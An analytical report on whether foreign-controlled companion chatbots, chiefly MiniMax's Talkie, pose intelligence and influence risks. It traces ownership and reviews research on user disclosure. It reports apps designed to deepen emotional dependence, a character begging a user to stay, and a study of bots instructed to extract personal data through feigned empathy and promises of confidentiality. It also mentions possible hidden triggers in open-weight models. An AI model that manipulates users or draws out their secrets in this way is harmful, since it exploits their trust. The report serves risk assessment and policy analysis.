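# Foreign-Controlled Companion Chatbots as an Intelligence and Influence Risk

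## What companion chatbots are and why foreign control is a security question

A companion chatbot is an AI chat app designed for a continuing emotional, romantic or friendly relationship with the user. It has a persona (a name, a personality, often a face and a voice) and keeps a memory of the user. The number of active companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 86 in 2024 and 337 in July 2025, according to counts cited in *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 72 percent of whom had tried an AI companion at least once.

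Some of the most popular companion apps, such as Talkie from the Shanghai company MiniMax, belong to companies abroad, especially in China. Here, foreign control means that a person or company abroad can decide, through ownership, law or operations, what data an app collects or what messages it sends users. It worries the US government most when the country is a "foreign adversary", a designation in US law that covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, among others.

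### How a companion works

A companion chatbot runs a short routine afresh for every message, though the user experiences one continuous acquaintance. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (Fabes, Martin and colleagues, 2026) breaks this routine into its steps. When a message arrives, the app assembles a block of text containing a persona file (the character's name, age, backstory and manner), the facts and summaries it has saved about the user, the recent conversation and the new message. The app passes this text to a language model, a neural network that continues a text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It then displays the continuation as the character's reply and saves the exchange for next time. For good-morning greetings, a separate scheduling program instructs the model on a timer to write one.

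A companion chatbot comes across as attentive by naming the user's emotion, rephrasing what the user said, confirming that the feeling makes sense, recalling an earlier detail, and matching the user's way of talking. A developer can strengthen or weaken any of these behaviors in the persona file.

None of this changes the model, which all of an app's users generally share. The saved text is what differs between users. Fabes and colleagues predict that someone who opened a second session with the same persona and model, but without the history, would feel that they had met somebody else. The relationship is stored in files that the operator can read, edit, export or delete, which is the important fact for security. Anyone who holds the files has the conversations, and editing the persona file changes what the character says to one user or to all of them.

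The company named on a companion app often does not run the model behind it. Oversecured's *That AI you confide in may be an open book*, a blog post by a security firm, describes many companion apps as "wrappers": the app's developer handles accounts and stored data and adds a personality, while another company supplies the AI. That company, called an inference provider, runs the model and returns its answers to the app. Other developers use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own servers. So companies in more than one country may see a conversation or shape the replies.

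Companion apps earn money mainly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, and *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) ties their revenue directly to how much people use them. In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues tested five widely used apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) as new users, before and after paying. All five sold an in-app currency, and Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users a little of it for opening the app each day. Replika also showed entries from the character's "diary", some of which nudged the user to disclose more about themselves. When the tester said they would unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character begged them to stay. These were single sessions by new users, so they show how the apps are designed more than their long-run effects. But they do show that a commercial motive is enough to produce a long and intimate record of a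 user, without any government involvement.

### How it differs from an assistant and from a video feed

Companion chatbots run on the same kind of model as general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, but they differ in purpose. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) identifies a companion by its offer of social companionship, whether as friend, mentor, relative or romantic partner, and Fabes and colleagues likewise require that companionship be the product's main aim. People also use general assistants for emotional support. Rauh and colleagues cite a global survey from June 2025 in which 70.5 percent of respondents used AI this way, far more than companion apps alone could explain. Users can therefore have conversations with a foreign-controlled assistant that are as private as those with a companion, and a rule covering only companions would miss them. Companions, however, are designed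 to solicit such conversations and keep users coming back to continue them.

TikTok's algorithm picks videos for each user based on what that user has watched, followed and commented on, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). Its operator infers tastes from behavior and can exert influence by promoting or demoting videos, most of which other people made. A companion chatbot's operator instead receives what users write about their own lives, and its system composes the replies. Chip Usher, who spent 32 years at the CIA, called this "much more direct" in SpyCast's podcast interview *AI Companions May Be China's Next Recruitment Tool* (2026), because the AI can answer questions and counter the user's arguments. This influence is probably also harder to police. Researchers can open test accounts on a video platform and compare the feeds, but a companion's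 replies depend on months of private history that a test account lacks.

### Two risks, and what each requires

The intelligence risk is that a state obtains conversations and uses them to profile, blackmail or recruit people. The influence risk is that a state changes what the companion says to change what its users believe or do. When a state or its agents do this covertly or deceptively to people abroad, it is an influence operation. The two risks depend on different facts, though much of the writing on companions conflates them.

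For the intelligence risk to end in harm, all of these must hold:

1. Somebody of interest to the state uses the app: an official, a soldier, an engineer, a dissident, or a relative of one.
2. That person tells the companion something useful, and the app keeps it. (The research term for telling another party personal facts, feelings or secrets is self-disclosure.)
3. The state can get the record in readable form, by legal order, through an insider or by hacking, and can tie the account to a real person.
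4. The state picks that person out from all the other users and acts on what it has learned.

A fifth condition is that the conversation must give the state something it could not have got as easily elsewhere, because otherwise restricting the app would prevent nothing.

The influence risk has its own list:

1. The state can direct whoever writes the persona files, chooses or trains the model, or schedules the messages.
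2. It wants to use that power on these users, and accepts that exposure could cost the company its foreign market.
3. The altered replies reach enough people, or the right few, on a subject that the state cares about.
4. The replies move beliefs or behavior further than the users' other sources would have, and for long enough to matter.
5. Nobody notices in time to stop it.

The more conditions a threat depends on, the less likely they are all to hold. Five independent conditions that each have a 70 percent chance of holding will all hold about 17 percent of the time. Real conditions are not independent, because a state that has chosen a target will work on each obstacle in turn, so this calculation is only a reason not to treat one alarming fact, such as a Chinese owner, as the whole case. A large user base also raises the risk. If an app has ten million users and each has a one-in-a-million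 chance of serious harm, the expected number of people harmed is still ten, and one well-placed person may be enough for an intelligence service.

The two risks also require different kinds of access. A single stolen copy of the database can be enough for blackmail, but steering the chatbot's replies requires ongoing control of the app's operations.

### The tools that TikTok made familiar

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign acquisitions of American businesses, and some smaller investments, for national security risk. Deals it has the legal power to review are called covered transactions. CFIUS can clear a deal, negotiate binding safeguards in a mitigation agreement, or refer the deal to the president, who can block or unwind it.

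A forced sale is a government order that a foreign owner sell an app or lose access to the country's market. The main US law on forced sales is the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act of 2024 (PAFACA), which named TikTok and lets the president designate other apps. According to Kazemi (2025), in *SCOTUS Upholds TikTok Ban*, the law covers apps with more than a million monthly users whose owners are controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

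Data localization rules require a company to store, process or access data only inside a given country. They address the intelligence risk but do little about the influence risk, because an operator could keep every transcript in Texas and still take instructions from Beijing on what the character should say.

TikTok brought all three into public debate. In 2020, President Trump ordered its Chinese parent, ByteDance, to divest. A negotiation over safeguards failed, and the company's "Project Texas" plan proposed keeping American data with the US firm Oracle. PAFACA followed, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

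### The case for concern and the case against

Leah Siskind and Nidhi Ummettala argue that companion chatbots are a security concern in *China Is Treating AI Companions as a National Security Risk* (July 2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute. They say companions collect intimate information and influence users over months or years, which makes manipulation possible. They also argue that the US government assesses companions only as consumer products, while China's new companion rules include national security as an aim. They want national security agencies to review the apps alongside consumer regulators. However, the brief gives no example of a state exploiting a companion. The harms it documents are consumer harms, chiefly the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI, an American service.

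Stewart Baker, a lawyer and former senior official at the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security, has compared DeepSeek with TikTok. Tau (2025), in *DeepSeek could send sensitive user information to Chinese state-owned telecoms company*, quotes him as saying that DeepSeek raises all the same concerns, and that what people tell it is "highly likely to be of more national security and personal significance". Baker was talking about a general assistant, into which people also paste business documents. His point about personal significance applies well to companion chatbots, but whether what people tell them matters to national security depends on who the users are.

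Others describe how the harm might come about. Usher compares a companion to a case officer, an intelligence officer who recruits and runs spies, because it learns what motivates a person and where they are vulnerable. A companion can do this with tens of thousands of people in a day. He also imagines a trusted companion influencing its user by beginning to suggest that Taiwan belongs to China. E-International Relations' *AI Companions and the Threat of Weaponized Synthetic Intimacy* argues that the danger comes from how a companion's messages reach the user, as care and support instead of information. ChinaTalk's *The US-China AI Companion Race* goes furthest, forecasting that companions will be the century's most important intelligence battleground and calling for an immediate ban on Chinese ones in the US market.

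These are scenarios, and the critics' first complaint is that there is no evidence beyond them. Usher himself says he worries that Chinese services are thinking about companions and may soon deploy them, and when his interviewer raised North Korea, he said he had no specific evidence. The Internet Governance Project's *Embarrassing the Future* (2025), a response to the TikTok ruling, objects that the FBI never gave a plausible account of how the app's data could endanger the whole nation. The Court required less, accepting as a reasonable inference that China might use ByteDance to reach the data. Some of the Project's arguments are also weaker when applied to companion apps. It suggests that embarrassing TikTok videos are already public, but confessions to a companion are private. It also points out that everyone knows where TikTok comes from, which is far from true of a little-known companion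 app.

The critics have a stronger point when they say that domestic apps collect the same data. McBrien (2025) writes in *In TikTok v. Garland, Supreme Court Sends Good Vibes for Privacy Laws* that TikTok is "far from the only company abusing Americans' personal data". Among companion apps, Rauh and colleagues found that the policies of Linky and Nomi both allowed use of data for "any purpose", though Linky's terms are governed by Singapore law and Nomi's by Maryland law. The FBI (2026) publicly warned that China's security laws could give its government access to app data, but added that the risks are not specific to foreign-developed apps.

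Among these critics, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued in its statement on the TikTok ruling that foreign governments can steal, scrape or buy Americans' data whatever happens to one app, and that only a comprehensive privacy law would help. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, likewise proposes a federal law that would bind Chinese, American and other companies alike. Commentary in Fortune (2025) warns that if PAFACA is applied to DeepSeek, the United States may end up banning any Chinese app that becomes popular.

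A strong privacy law would leave fewer stored conversations for any state to take, whoever owned the app, which is an advantage over bans that target one owner at a time. It would do less about an owner whose home government can secretly compel disclosure, and almost nothing about the content of a companion's messages. The disagreement is therefore about how much danger foreign control adds beyond what a general law could address, and the answer may well differ from app to app.

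An assessment of a particular app should begin with who controls it, because the other questions depend on that. The next questions are what users tell the app, whether a foreign state could get the conversations, whether the app could sway its users, and what states have actually done. Legal powers, data localization, and the drawbacks of restriction follow, in that order.

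## Finding out who controls a companion app

An app store names the seller of every app, but the seller may be a small subsidiary of a company in another country. The people who vote the shares, run the servers, write the personas and train the model may be in other places. An assessor has to trace each of them. The order below is convenient because the assessor can usually tell from each answer which document to open next.

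| What to find | Where to look | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | App store listing, terms of service | The name may have no visible link to the parent |
| Registered company | Company register of the seller's country | It gives a legal address, which may be only a mailbox, and some registers leave out the owners |
| Parent | Listing prospectus, annual report | Private companies rarely publish either, and a parent can control a company by contract without owning shares |
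| Shareholders | Prospectus, stock exchange filings | A small holding can carry most of the votes |
| Staff | Prospectus, job advertisements, staff profiles | An office address does not show who can log in to the servers |
| Servers | Privacy policy, network test | Policies list what a company may do, and a test sees only the first server |
| Model supplier | Privacy policy, supplier contracts | An app can change supplier overnight |

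In a network test, a researcher installs the app on a phone, passes its traffic through a computer that logs it, and looks up who operates the addresses the app contacts. The test can reveal that an app sends data somewhere its privacy policy doesn't mention. It can't rule out foreign access to user data, because many services respond through a server near the user. A phone in Ohio may contact only a machine in Ohio, and the test can't show where that machine sends the data or who logs in to it from abroad.

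### Tracing Talkie

Talkie is a good app to practice on because its parent is a public company. Its App Store page listed the seller as SUBSUP Pte. Ltd. of Singapore until Apple removed the app in November 2026, according to *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation* (Faisal, 2026). Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, also names Subsup of Singapore as the developer in its guide to the app. Someone who checked only these two sources would classify Talkie as Singaporean.

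The link to China is in the prospectus for MiniMax's Hong Kong listing on January 9, 2026. SUBSUP is a wholly owned MiniMax subsidiary, founded in September 2022 to operate the group's consumer products. The main subsidiaries that develop MiniMax's models and products are in Shanghai and Beijing. The group's parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands, as is common for Chinese firms that list abroad.

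Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, controls the company, but press reports are not a reliable source on this. Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* names the controlling shareholders as Alibaba, the game studio miHoYo, the investment firm IDG and Tencent. Just before the listing, Yan's companies held 79.1 million of MiniMax's 280.1 million shares, or 28 percent. Nearly all of these carried ten votes each on most matters, which gave him about 75 percent of the votes. Alibaba's 13.7 percent of the shares carried only 3.6 percent of the votes. The listing reduced these percentages, but MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) still describes the company as controlled through weighted voting rights.

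Investors with clear links to the Chinese state own very little of MiniMax. Before the listing, two funds controlled by the state insurer China Life held 1.13 percent of the shares. Funds run by subsidiaries of the state-backed investment bank CICC held 0.37 percent, and a fund of the state broadcaster and a Shanghai government AI fund held 0.32 percent each. Together they held about 2.1 percent of the shares and 0.6 percent of the votes. These totals are minimums, since other shareholding funds may have state money further up their ownership chains. A small stake can still matter if it comes with a board seat, but the early investors' special rights, including some rights to appoint directors, were due to end at the listing.

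So the Chinese state cannot outvote Yan. Its leverage over MiniMax would come from its legal power over a company that develops its products in China, which it would have even if it owned no shares.

MiniMax's history also shows how a company register can mislead. Chinese law caps foreign ownership of some online services at 50 percent, and MiniMax counts as foreign because it is a Cayman company. Until June 2025, it therefore controlled one of its main Chinese companies, Shanghai MiniMax, through contracts. The registered shareholders were Yan and an employee, so a search of the register would have shown two private individuals and no parent company. MiniMax has since bought Shanghai MiniMax outright. But the web domain of Xingye, Talkie's counterpart for the Chinese market, went to two new companies outside the listed group, which were set up under Yan to hold the operating licenses.

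### Talkie's staff, model and servers

MiniMax's leadership kept Talkie's US presence low-profile because they feared a ban, according to sources in KrASIA's *Talkie's global traction puts MiniMax in AI's top tier, but risks loom*, a translated report from the Chinese outlet 36Kr. Fear of a ban gives the company a motive to sell under an unfamiliar name, but Chinese app makers also often sell abroad through Singapore for ordinary tax and payment reasons.

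Talkie's characters run on MiniMax's own models, according to the prospectus. Because the same group trains the models and operates the app, it has the technical means to change how the characters behave and what they tell users. This does not establish whether Beijing could make MiniMax do so.

The least certain part of the trace is where the conversations are stored. MiniMax obtained separate legal opinions on data compliance in China, the United States and Singapore, which suggests that its data falls under all three legal systems but doesn't show where any of it is stored. MiniMax's *Revision of Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* refers to a cloud services agreement with Alibaba. This is also weak evidence of location, because Alibaba rents out servers in many countries and an AI company needs a lot of cloud capacity just to train models. MiniMax's *Privacy Policy* is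 an overview that refers users to a separate policy for each service. Until somebody compares Talkie's own policy with the results of a network test, an assessor should record the storage location as unknown and assume that staff in China can access the data.

### Talkie's size and what MiniMax built it to do

The research firm Unique estimated that Talkie had roughly 11 million monthly active users across its app and website in October 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Apple pulls MiniMax AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns* (2026). Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026) reports more than 50 million downloads from Google Play. Downloads include people who tried the app once and left, so the monthly figure is the better measure of exposure.

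MiniMax itself reports an average of 14.7 million monthly users in 2024 and 20.1 million in the first nine months of 2025. These figures are higher because they combine Talkie with Xingye. They also count devices and accounts, so a person with a phone and a tablet may be counted twice. None of these numbers is a count of Americans, though Talkie is particularly popular in the United States, the Philippines and Mexico.

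The two apps brought in $19.5 million in 2024, 64 percent of MiniMax's revenue. Three quarters of that came from advertising. The figures in the prospectus again differ from those in the press. KrASIA reported a forecast of $70 million in company revenue for 2024, which insiders thought might be too low, but actual revenue was $30.5 million. A Talkie manager also claimed that 80 percent of users who stayed for a week went on to pay, but the two apps had 585,500 paying users in 2024, about 4 percent of their average monthly users.

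Talkie has since become a much smaller part of MiniMax's business. Talkie and Xingye's combined share of revenue fell to 35 percent in the first nine months of 2025, and MiniMax stopped publishing the figure in 2026. If the two apps kept earning at their 2025 rate, they supplied about 11 percent of the company's $116.6 million in revenue in the first half of 2026.

This decline affects the influence risk in two ways. MiniMax could now survive losing Talkie's American users far more easily than in 2024, but it also has more foreign business to lose in a scandal. More than 70 percent of its $79 million revenue in 2025 came from international markets, according to MiniMax's *2025年度報告* (2026), the Chinese edition of its annual report. The second effect is probably larger, because being caught manipulating Talkie's users would put off customers for MiniMax's other products.

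On November 25, 2026, Britain's nonprofit Bureau of Investigative Journalism and Australia's ABC published a joint investigation of Talkie. Faisal reports that company documents showed MiniMax designed the app to deepen users' emotional bonds with its characters. The documents also gave average use of Talkie and Xingye as more than 70 minutes a day, according to Prokerala. This figure combines both apps, so Talkie's own average could be higher or lower.

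MiniMax's staff had described the same approach to 36Kr two years earlier. One product manager compared the app's appeal to that of a virtual pet. The manager had once told a character about wanting to visit Iceland, and in a later chat about holidays, the character asked whether the manager had gone.

Advertising revenue is enough to explain this design, and nothing reported from the documents points to a government purpose.

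### Who owns the other large companions

Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users in April 2025, according to Blake, Carter and Velloso (2025), in *Rapid Analysis*. Linky has more than 10 million Google Play downloads, and its developers took in $700,000 from in-app purchases in one month, according to Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare*.

In the table below, Talkie's ownership comes from company filings. The other owners are those generally reported up to 2025, and these listings need rechecking before use because private companies can change hands without a public announcement.

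| App | Reported owner | Control | Size | Still to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | MiniMax, through SUBSUP in Singapore | China | 11 million monthly users (October 2026) | Where it keeps conversations |
| Character.AI | Character Technologies, a private company in California | United States | Over 20 million monthly users (April 2025) | Any sale since 2025, and what rights Google has under its license to the technology |
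| Replika | Luka, a private company in California | United States | No comparable figure | Staff and contractors abroad |
| PolyBuzz | Cloud Whale Interactive Technology, reportedly tied to the Chinese education company Zuoyebang | Probably China | No comparable figure | The parent, which is the least certain entry here |
| Linky | Skywork AI in Singapore, part of Kunlun Tech in Beijing | China | Over 10 million Google Play downloads | Current seller and shareholders |

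Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, was born in Russia, but that alone does not make the app Russian. Her birthplace does not give the Russian government votes in the company, access to its servers or legal power to demand its data. Engineers in Russia with access to user data would be a concern, as would a Russian investor with a board seat. A state can also threaten an emigrant's relatives, but this applies to any employee of an American technology company who has family in that country. Background checks and limits on who can open user data address that risk better than ownership rules do.

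A foreign owner is also not always an adversary. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) interviewed Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a roleplay app called AICHIKI from Romania with his wife. The couple review flagged content themselves, which he said means they "have to read all kinds of crazy stuff". For an American user, the app is fully under foreign control, since two people abroad own it, set its rules and read some of what users write. But Romania is a NATO ally, and the main risk with a firm this small is probably that hackers could break in.

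### How much of the US market is foreign-controlled

By a rough estimate, a third of Americans who use dedicated companion apps use foreign-controlled ones, most of which are Chinese. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half.

Only two apps, Talkie and Character.AI, have usable counts. Talkie's 11 million monthly users are 35 percent of their combined total. Adding PolyBuzz and Linky would raise the foreign share, while adding Replika, Nomi and other American apps would lower it. The two counts are worldwide, 18 months apart and from different sources.

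Osawa reports in *A Booming Competitor to Character.AI Plots Its Next Move* that several tracking firms placed Talkie among the most-downloaded AI apps in the United States, which gives some support for a large Chinese presence. Apple has since removed Talkie, so new iPhone users can't download it, although installed copies still work. The foreign share would be far smaller if the market also included people who use ChatGPT or another general assistant for company.

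The estimate is good enough to show that Chinese companion apps are not a fringe product in the United States, but it is too weak to support any legal or regulatory finding. A firmer estimate would require buying monthly US user figures for each app from a measurement firm such as Sensor Tower and tracing each app's owner. Indicator counted almost 500 companion apps in the stores, so it would make sense to trace the owners of the 20 or so largest and trace others only if they grow.

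### American apps that use Chinese models

Suppose a company in California owns a companion app and gets its replies from MiniMax, which sells access to its models through its Open Platform. The company's shareholders and staff are American, and it stores its files in the United States. But each time a user sends a message, the app sends MiniMax the persona file, the saved facts about the user and the recent conversation, which are the most intimate part of the record. The app can leave out the user's name and payment details, which makes the user harder to identify, but people often mention their employer, their town and their spouse's name. MiniMax could also change the model that generates the replies without telling the California company.

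Neither an ownership search nor a network test would reveal this arrangement. The user's phone contacts only the Californian company's server, which then contacts MiniMax. MiniMax could not easily list the companion apps among its customers either. About 132,000 customers had used its Open Platform by September 2025. They sign up with little more than an email address, a phone number and a nickname, and MiniMax reported that it cannot reliably tell businesses from individual developers. The dependable evidence is the app owner's contracts and bills, which a government agency may be able to demand but an outside researcher usually cannot.

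Suppose the same company downloads one of MiniMax's open-weight models and runs it on servers in Oregon. The model is a file of numbers, and running it sends nothing to Shanghai. MiniMax can't read the conversations or alter the copy in Oregon. It can influence users only through what it trained into the model before release, such as a slant on Taiwan or, less plausibly, a hidden behavior triggered by a certain phrase. Any such flaw would be the same for all users and wouldn't change until the company installed a new version, so MiniMax couldn't use it to steer one chosen person week by week. Testers can also examine a fixed model for as long as they like, although they might still miss a well-hidden trigger.

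For security purposes, the app that calls MiniMax's service is partly foreign-controlled. The app that runs the downloaded model is American, but the model is worth testing.

Some apps fall between these two cases, because many companies can host the same open-weight model. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that its M2.5 model quickly topped the rankings on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes a developer's requests to whichever host is available or preferred. A companion app that buys M2.5 there might send conversations to a host in the United States or to MiniMax itself, depending on a setting that its users never see. An assessor therefore needs to find out who runs the model as well as who made it.

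A Chinese-owned companion app remains foreign-controlled even if it gets its replies from an American model. The American supplier sees the conversations and can cut off the app's access to the model, but the Chinese owner keeps the stored files and writes the personas.

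## Judging what users disclose to companions

Whoever controls a companion app can read its saved conversations, so an assessor needs to know how much users disclose, how sensitive the disclosures are, whether a reader could tie them to a named person, and whether any of the users would interest an intelligence service. Researchers have studied the amount and sensitivity in some detail, though mostly on ChatGPT. There appears to be no public count of officials, soldiers or contractors with security clearances on any companion app, so the assessor has to estimate that number.

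Most studies count all personal facts equally, whether a favorite band or a bankruptcy, but only some are useful to an intelligence service. A service can use debts, affairs, addictions and grudges against an employer to blackmail or recruit someone, and a job title, military unit or shift pattern to decide whom to target. High disclosure rates therefore overstate how much of the material an intelligence service could use.

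### Whether people confide more in a machine

The usual evidence that people disclose more when they think only a computer is listening is a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California. In it, 239 adults sat through a simulated medical intake interview with a "virtual human", an animated interviewer on a screen, as Hatmaker describes in *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor*. The researchers told some participants that a computer ran the interviewer and others that a person controlled it. Those who believed it was only a computer disclosed more openly and were less afraid to do so, according to Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* Lucas's team attributed this to the sense that nobody was observing or judging them.

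So the effect came from a belief, and a companion user can mistakenly hold the same belief. For example, the couple who run the roleplay app AICHIKI read the chats their system flags.

Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner (2018) found no such advantage for machines. In *Psychological, Relational, and Emotional Effects of Self-Disclosure After Conversations With a Chatbot*, they had 98 people chat online with a partner described as either a chatbot or a person, though a person wrote all the replies. Talking about feelings helped people more than talking about facts, and it helped them equally whether they believed their partner was a chatbot or a person. The experiment was mainly about the effects of disclosure, not its amount, so it doesn't contradict Lucas, but it suggests that people respond to a sympathetic chatbot much as they respond to a sympathetic stranger.

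PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* points the opposite way from Lucas. The effects it describes were modest, but they appeared even when people suspected they were talking to a bot.

The setting probably explains much of the disagreement. Patients in a clinic fear being judged, and a machine removes that fear, whereas in casual chat a human manner makes people more forthcoming. A companion has a human manner but no apparent human listener, so users can reasonably be expected to confide in it about as freely as in a sympathetic acquaintance. These experiments don't show that users tell it more than they would tell a close friend.

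### What a chatbot can draw out on purpose

An owner who wanted intelligence could have the chatbot ask users for it. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 502 adults, mostly from Britain, the rest of Europe and the United States. Each person chatted with one of 12 bots, which combined three open-weight models with four sets of instructions. The benign bots had ordinary instructions. The direct bots asked for personal information at every turn. The user-benefit bots answered the user's request before asking. The reciprocal bots also offered empathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality. The researchers then used software to count personal details in the transcripts across 103 categories.

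More than 90 percent of people who talked to a prying bot disclosed some personal data. Only 24 percent filled in anything when the researchers offered people a voluntary form before the chat and promised a more personal experience. The benign bots seldom asked for personal data and got almost none.

By simple count, the reciprocal bots collected significantly less information than the direct and user-benefit bots, although the abstract gives the impression that they collected the most. Users rated the reciprocal bots the least risky of the prying bots and trusted them about as much as the benign ones. Users also lied to them less, so the information they collected was of better quality. The researchers identified 40 participants who gave provably false answers, such as ones that contradicted their profiles on the recruitment site. Of these, 33 had talked to a direct or user-benefit bot and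 only four to a reciprocal one.

The reciprocal bots are the closest to a companion, and their behavior came entirely from written instructions. An owner could add similar instructions to a persona file in an afternoon. The trial may understate how much users would tell a companion, because participants had one short chat with an unfamiliar bot, while a companion can talk with a user for months. It may also overstate it, because participants knew they were taking part in university research, which may have made them more trusting. Most of what they disclosed was mild. Age, hobbies and country came up most often, and health and income much less.

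### What people disclose in ordinary use

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison between companionship and other uses. Its 300 participants, from the United States and four European countries, requested their ChatGPT histories under EU data protection rules and donated them, about 825,000 exchanges in all. A language model labeled each exchange by the role the user gave ChatGPT and by whether the user's message contained personal data. It found personal data in more than 35 percent of exchanges where the user treated ChatGPT as a companion, compared with 18 to 20 percent where the user treated it as an adviser or an assistant.

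Role-play weakens this result. It was the topic of 43 percent of the companion conversations, while mental health accounted for another 24 percent. A user who writes "my husband is a colonel" in a romance plot may not have a husband, but the labeling model could easily count the statement as a disclosure. The sample also leans toward heavy users, since Karnam and colleagues included only people with at least 100 conversations over 90 days or more.

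For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Of 1.24 million messages, 34.5 percent contained personal information. A quarter of those messages concerned the user's job or education, 11 percent location, 6 percent money, and 1.7 percent sex or dating. About 8,000 messages contained account credentials.

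The most compromising topics make up a small share of messages here, but they can add up for a frequent user. Sex and dating came up in about 0.6 percent of all messages, so users who had sent 1,000 messages would average about six on the subject, though a minority of users probably account for most of them. These logs also come from assistants, which people often use for homework and office tasks. A companion's logs should contain proportionally more about love and less about such tasks.

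Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who used the companion service Character.AI, and 237 of them donated 4,664 chat sessions. Users sought emotional or social support in 80 percent of the sessions and played out romance in 68 percent. Where users disclosed a lot about themselves, the main themes were emotional distress (61 percent), suicidal thoughts (18 percent) and substance use (17.5 percent). People with fewer close friends and relatives said they disclosed more, and isolation can make a person easier to recruit.

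Character.AI is a roleplay platform, so some of this distress must belong to fictional characters rather than users. But self-selection probably makes the sample understate what users disclose. Four in five of those surveyed donated no chats, and people with something to hide are presumably among the least willing to share theirs with researchers.

Surveys give much lower figures. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports the survey in which 72 percent of teenagers had tried a companion, run by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children's use of technology. Of the 758 who had used a companion, 24 percent said they had ever shared personal or private information with one, including 4 percent who did so frequently, and 74 percent said they never had. Yet in the donated ChatGPT histories, more than 90 percent of participants had disclosed personal data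 by mid-2025.

Part of the gap exists because the survey included teenagers who had tried a companion once out of curiosity. The wording also matters, because Robb and Mann gave "real name, location, secrets" as examples, and a teenager who spends an hour describing a fight with her father may not think of it as any of these. In the same survey, 33 percent had discussed something important or serious with a companion instead of a person. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a later survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, found that 37 percent of those who used any AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it.

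Even so, the 74 percent figure is evidence of restraint. Many people treat companions as a game, and many keep identifying details out of the chat. Few teenagers will interest a foreign intelligence service themselves, but some have a parent who does, and a lonely child may well mention that the parent has deployed again.

### What a model can infer from casual text

Users also reveal facts they never state. For example, a user might tell a companion that they are "back on mids" this week and will "PCS in June". Mids are night shifts, and PCS is American military shorthand for a permanent change of station, so the user probably belongs to a service family. Later complaints about the humidity and the traffic on a certain bridge would narrow down the base.

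A language model can make such guesses because its training text includes a great deal of writing by soldiers, nurses and people from every region. An analyst can give the model a transcript, ask it to guess the writer's job, home and health and explain why, then reuse the same request on millions of other transcripts. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the first comprehensive study of this ability, concluded that models could infer personal facts at a previously impossible scale. It also found that ordinary anonymization of the text did not prevent this.

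In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) took 240 profiles from a US health survey, had one model play each person and another play a supportive chatbot, and then asked a model to guess 21 facts about the person from the transcript alone. The guessing model found enough evidence to guess roughly nine facts per conversation, and its first guess was right 76.5 percent of the time. For mental health conditions, the figure was 95 percent.

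Occupation, which would matter more to a spy, was harder to infer. Only 45 percent of the conversations gave a clue to it, and the model's first guess was right in 65 percent of those, or about 29 percent of all conversations. The simulated patients mentioned work more than real ones do. In transcripts of real counseling sessions, the model found a clue to occupation in only 26 percent. If it guessed equally well on those, it would get the occupation right in about 17 percent of sessions. Real clients revealed their age and region far more often than the simulated patients did, so the simulation understated those risks. A companion user might have hundreds of conversations, which should raise all these figures, but Wang and colleagues tested only one per person.

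Zaman and Garimella ran a similar test on their dataset of real ChatGPT histories. They deleted messages in which users stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then had a model guess users' traits from the remaining messages. They scored the guesses with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket, compared with 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23 for always giving the most common answer. The country score may slightly overstate the model's ability, because the deletion step did not target place names and most Brazilians write in Portuguese.

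The errors followed stereotypes. The model treated technical talk as a sign of a young Western man, so it classified half the women as men and identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. A service that relied on such guesses would tend to overlook someone like a female weapons engineer in her fifties. Zaman and Garimella used a model from 2024, and current models probably do better.

For 212 of the Indian users, they also had the same model make its guesses from Google and YouTube histories. Chats gave better guesses about education and voting preference, while searches gave better guesses about religion and income. So for basic facts about a person, a chat log is about as revealing as a search history, which weakens the case that companions give a state something it could not get elsewhere. A companion's log adds the user's own account of what they want, fear and resent, which these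 accuracy scores don't measure.

### Tying a conversation to a named person

A profile is not much use to an intelligence service until it has a name attached. The app's operator can usually attach one easily, because the account record may hold an email address, a phone number, payment details and the phone's network address. Users don't have to type their names, and few do so often. Personal identifiers appeared in only about 0.7 percent of the messages that Zaman and Garimella collected.

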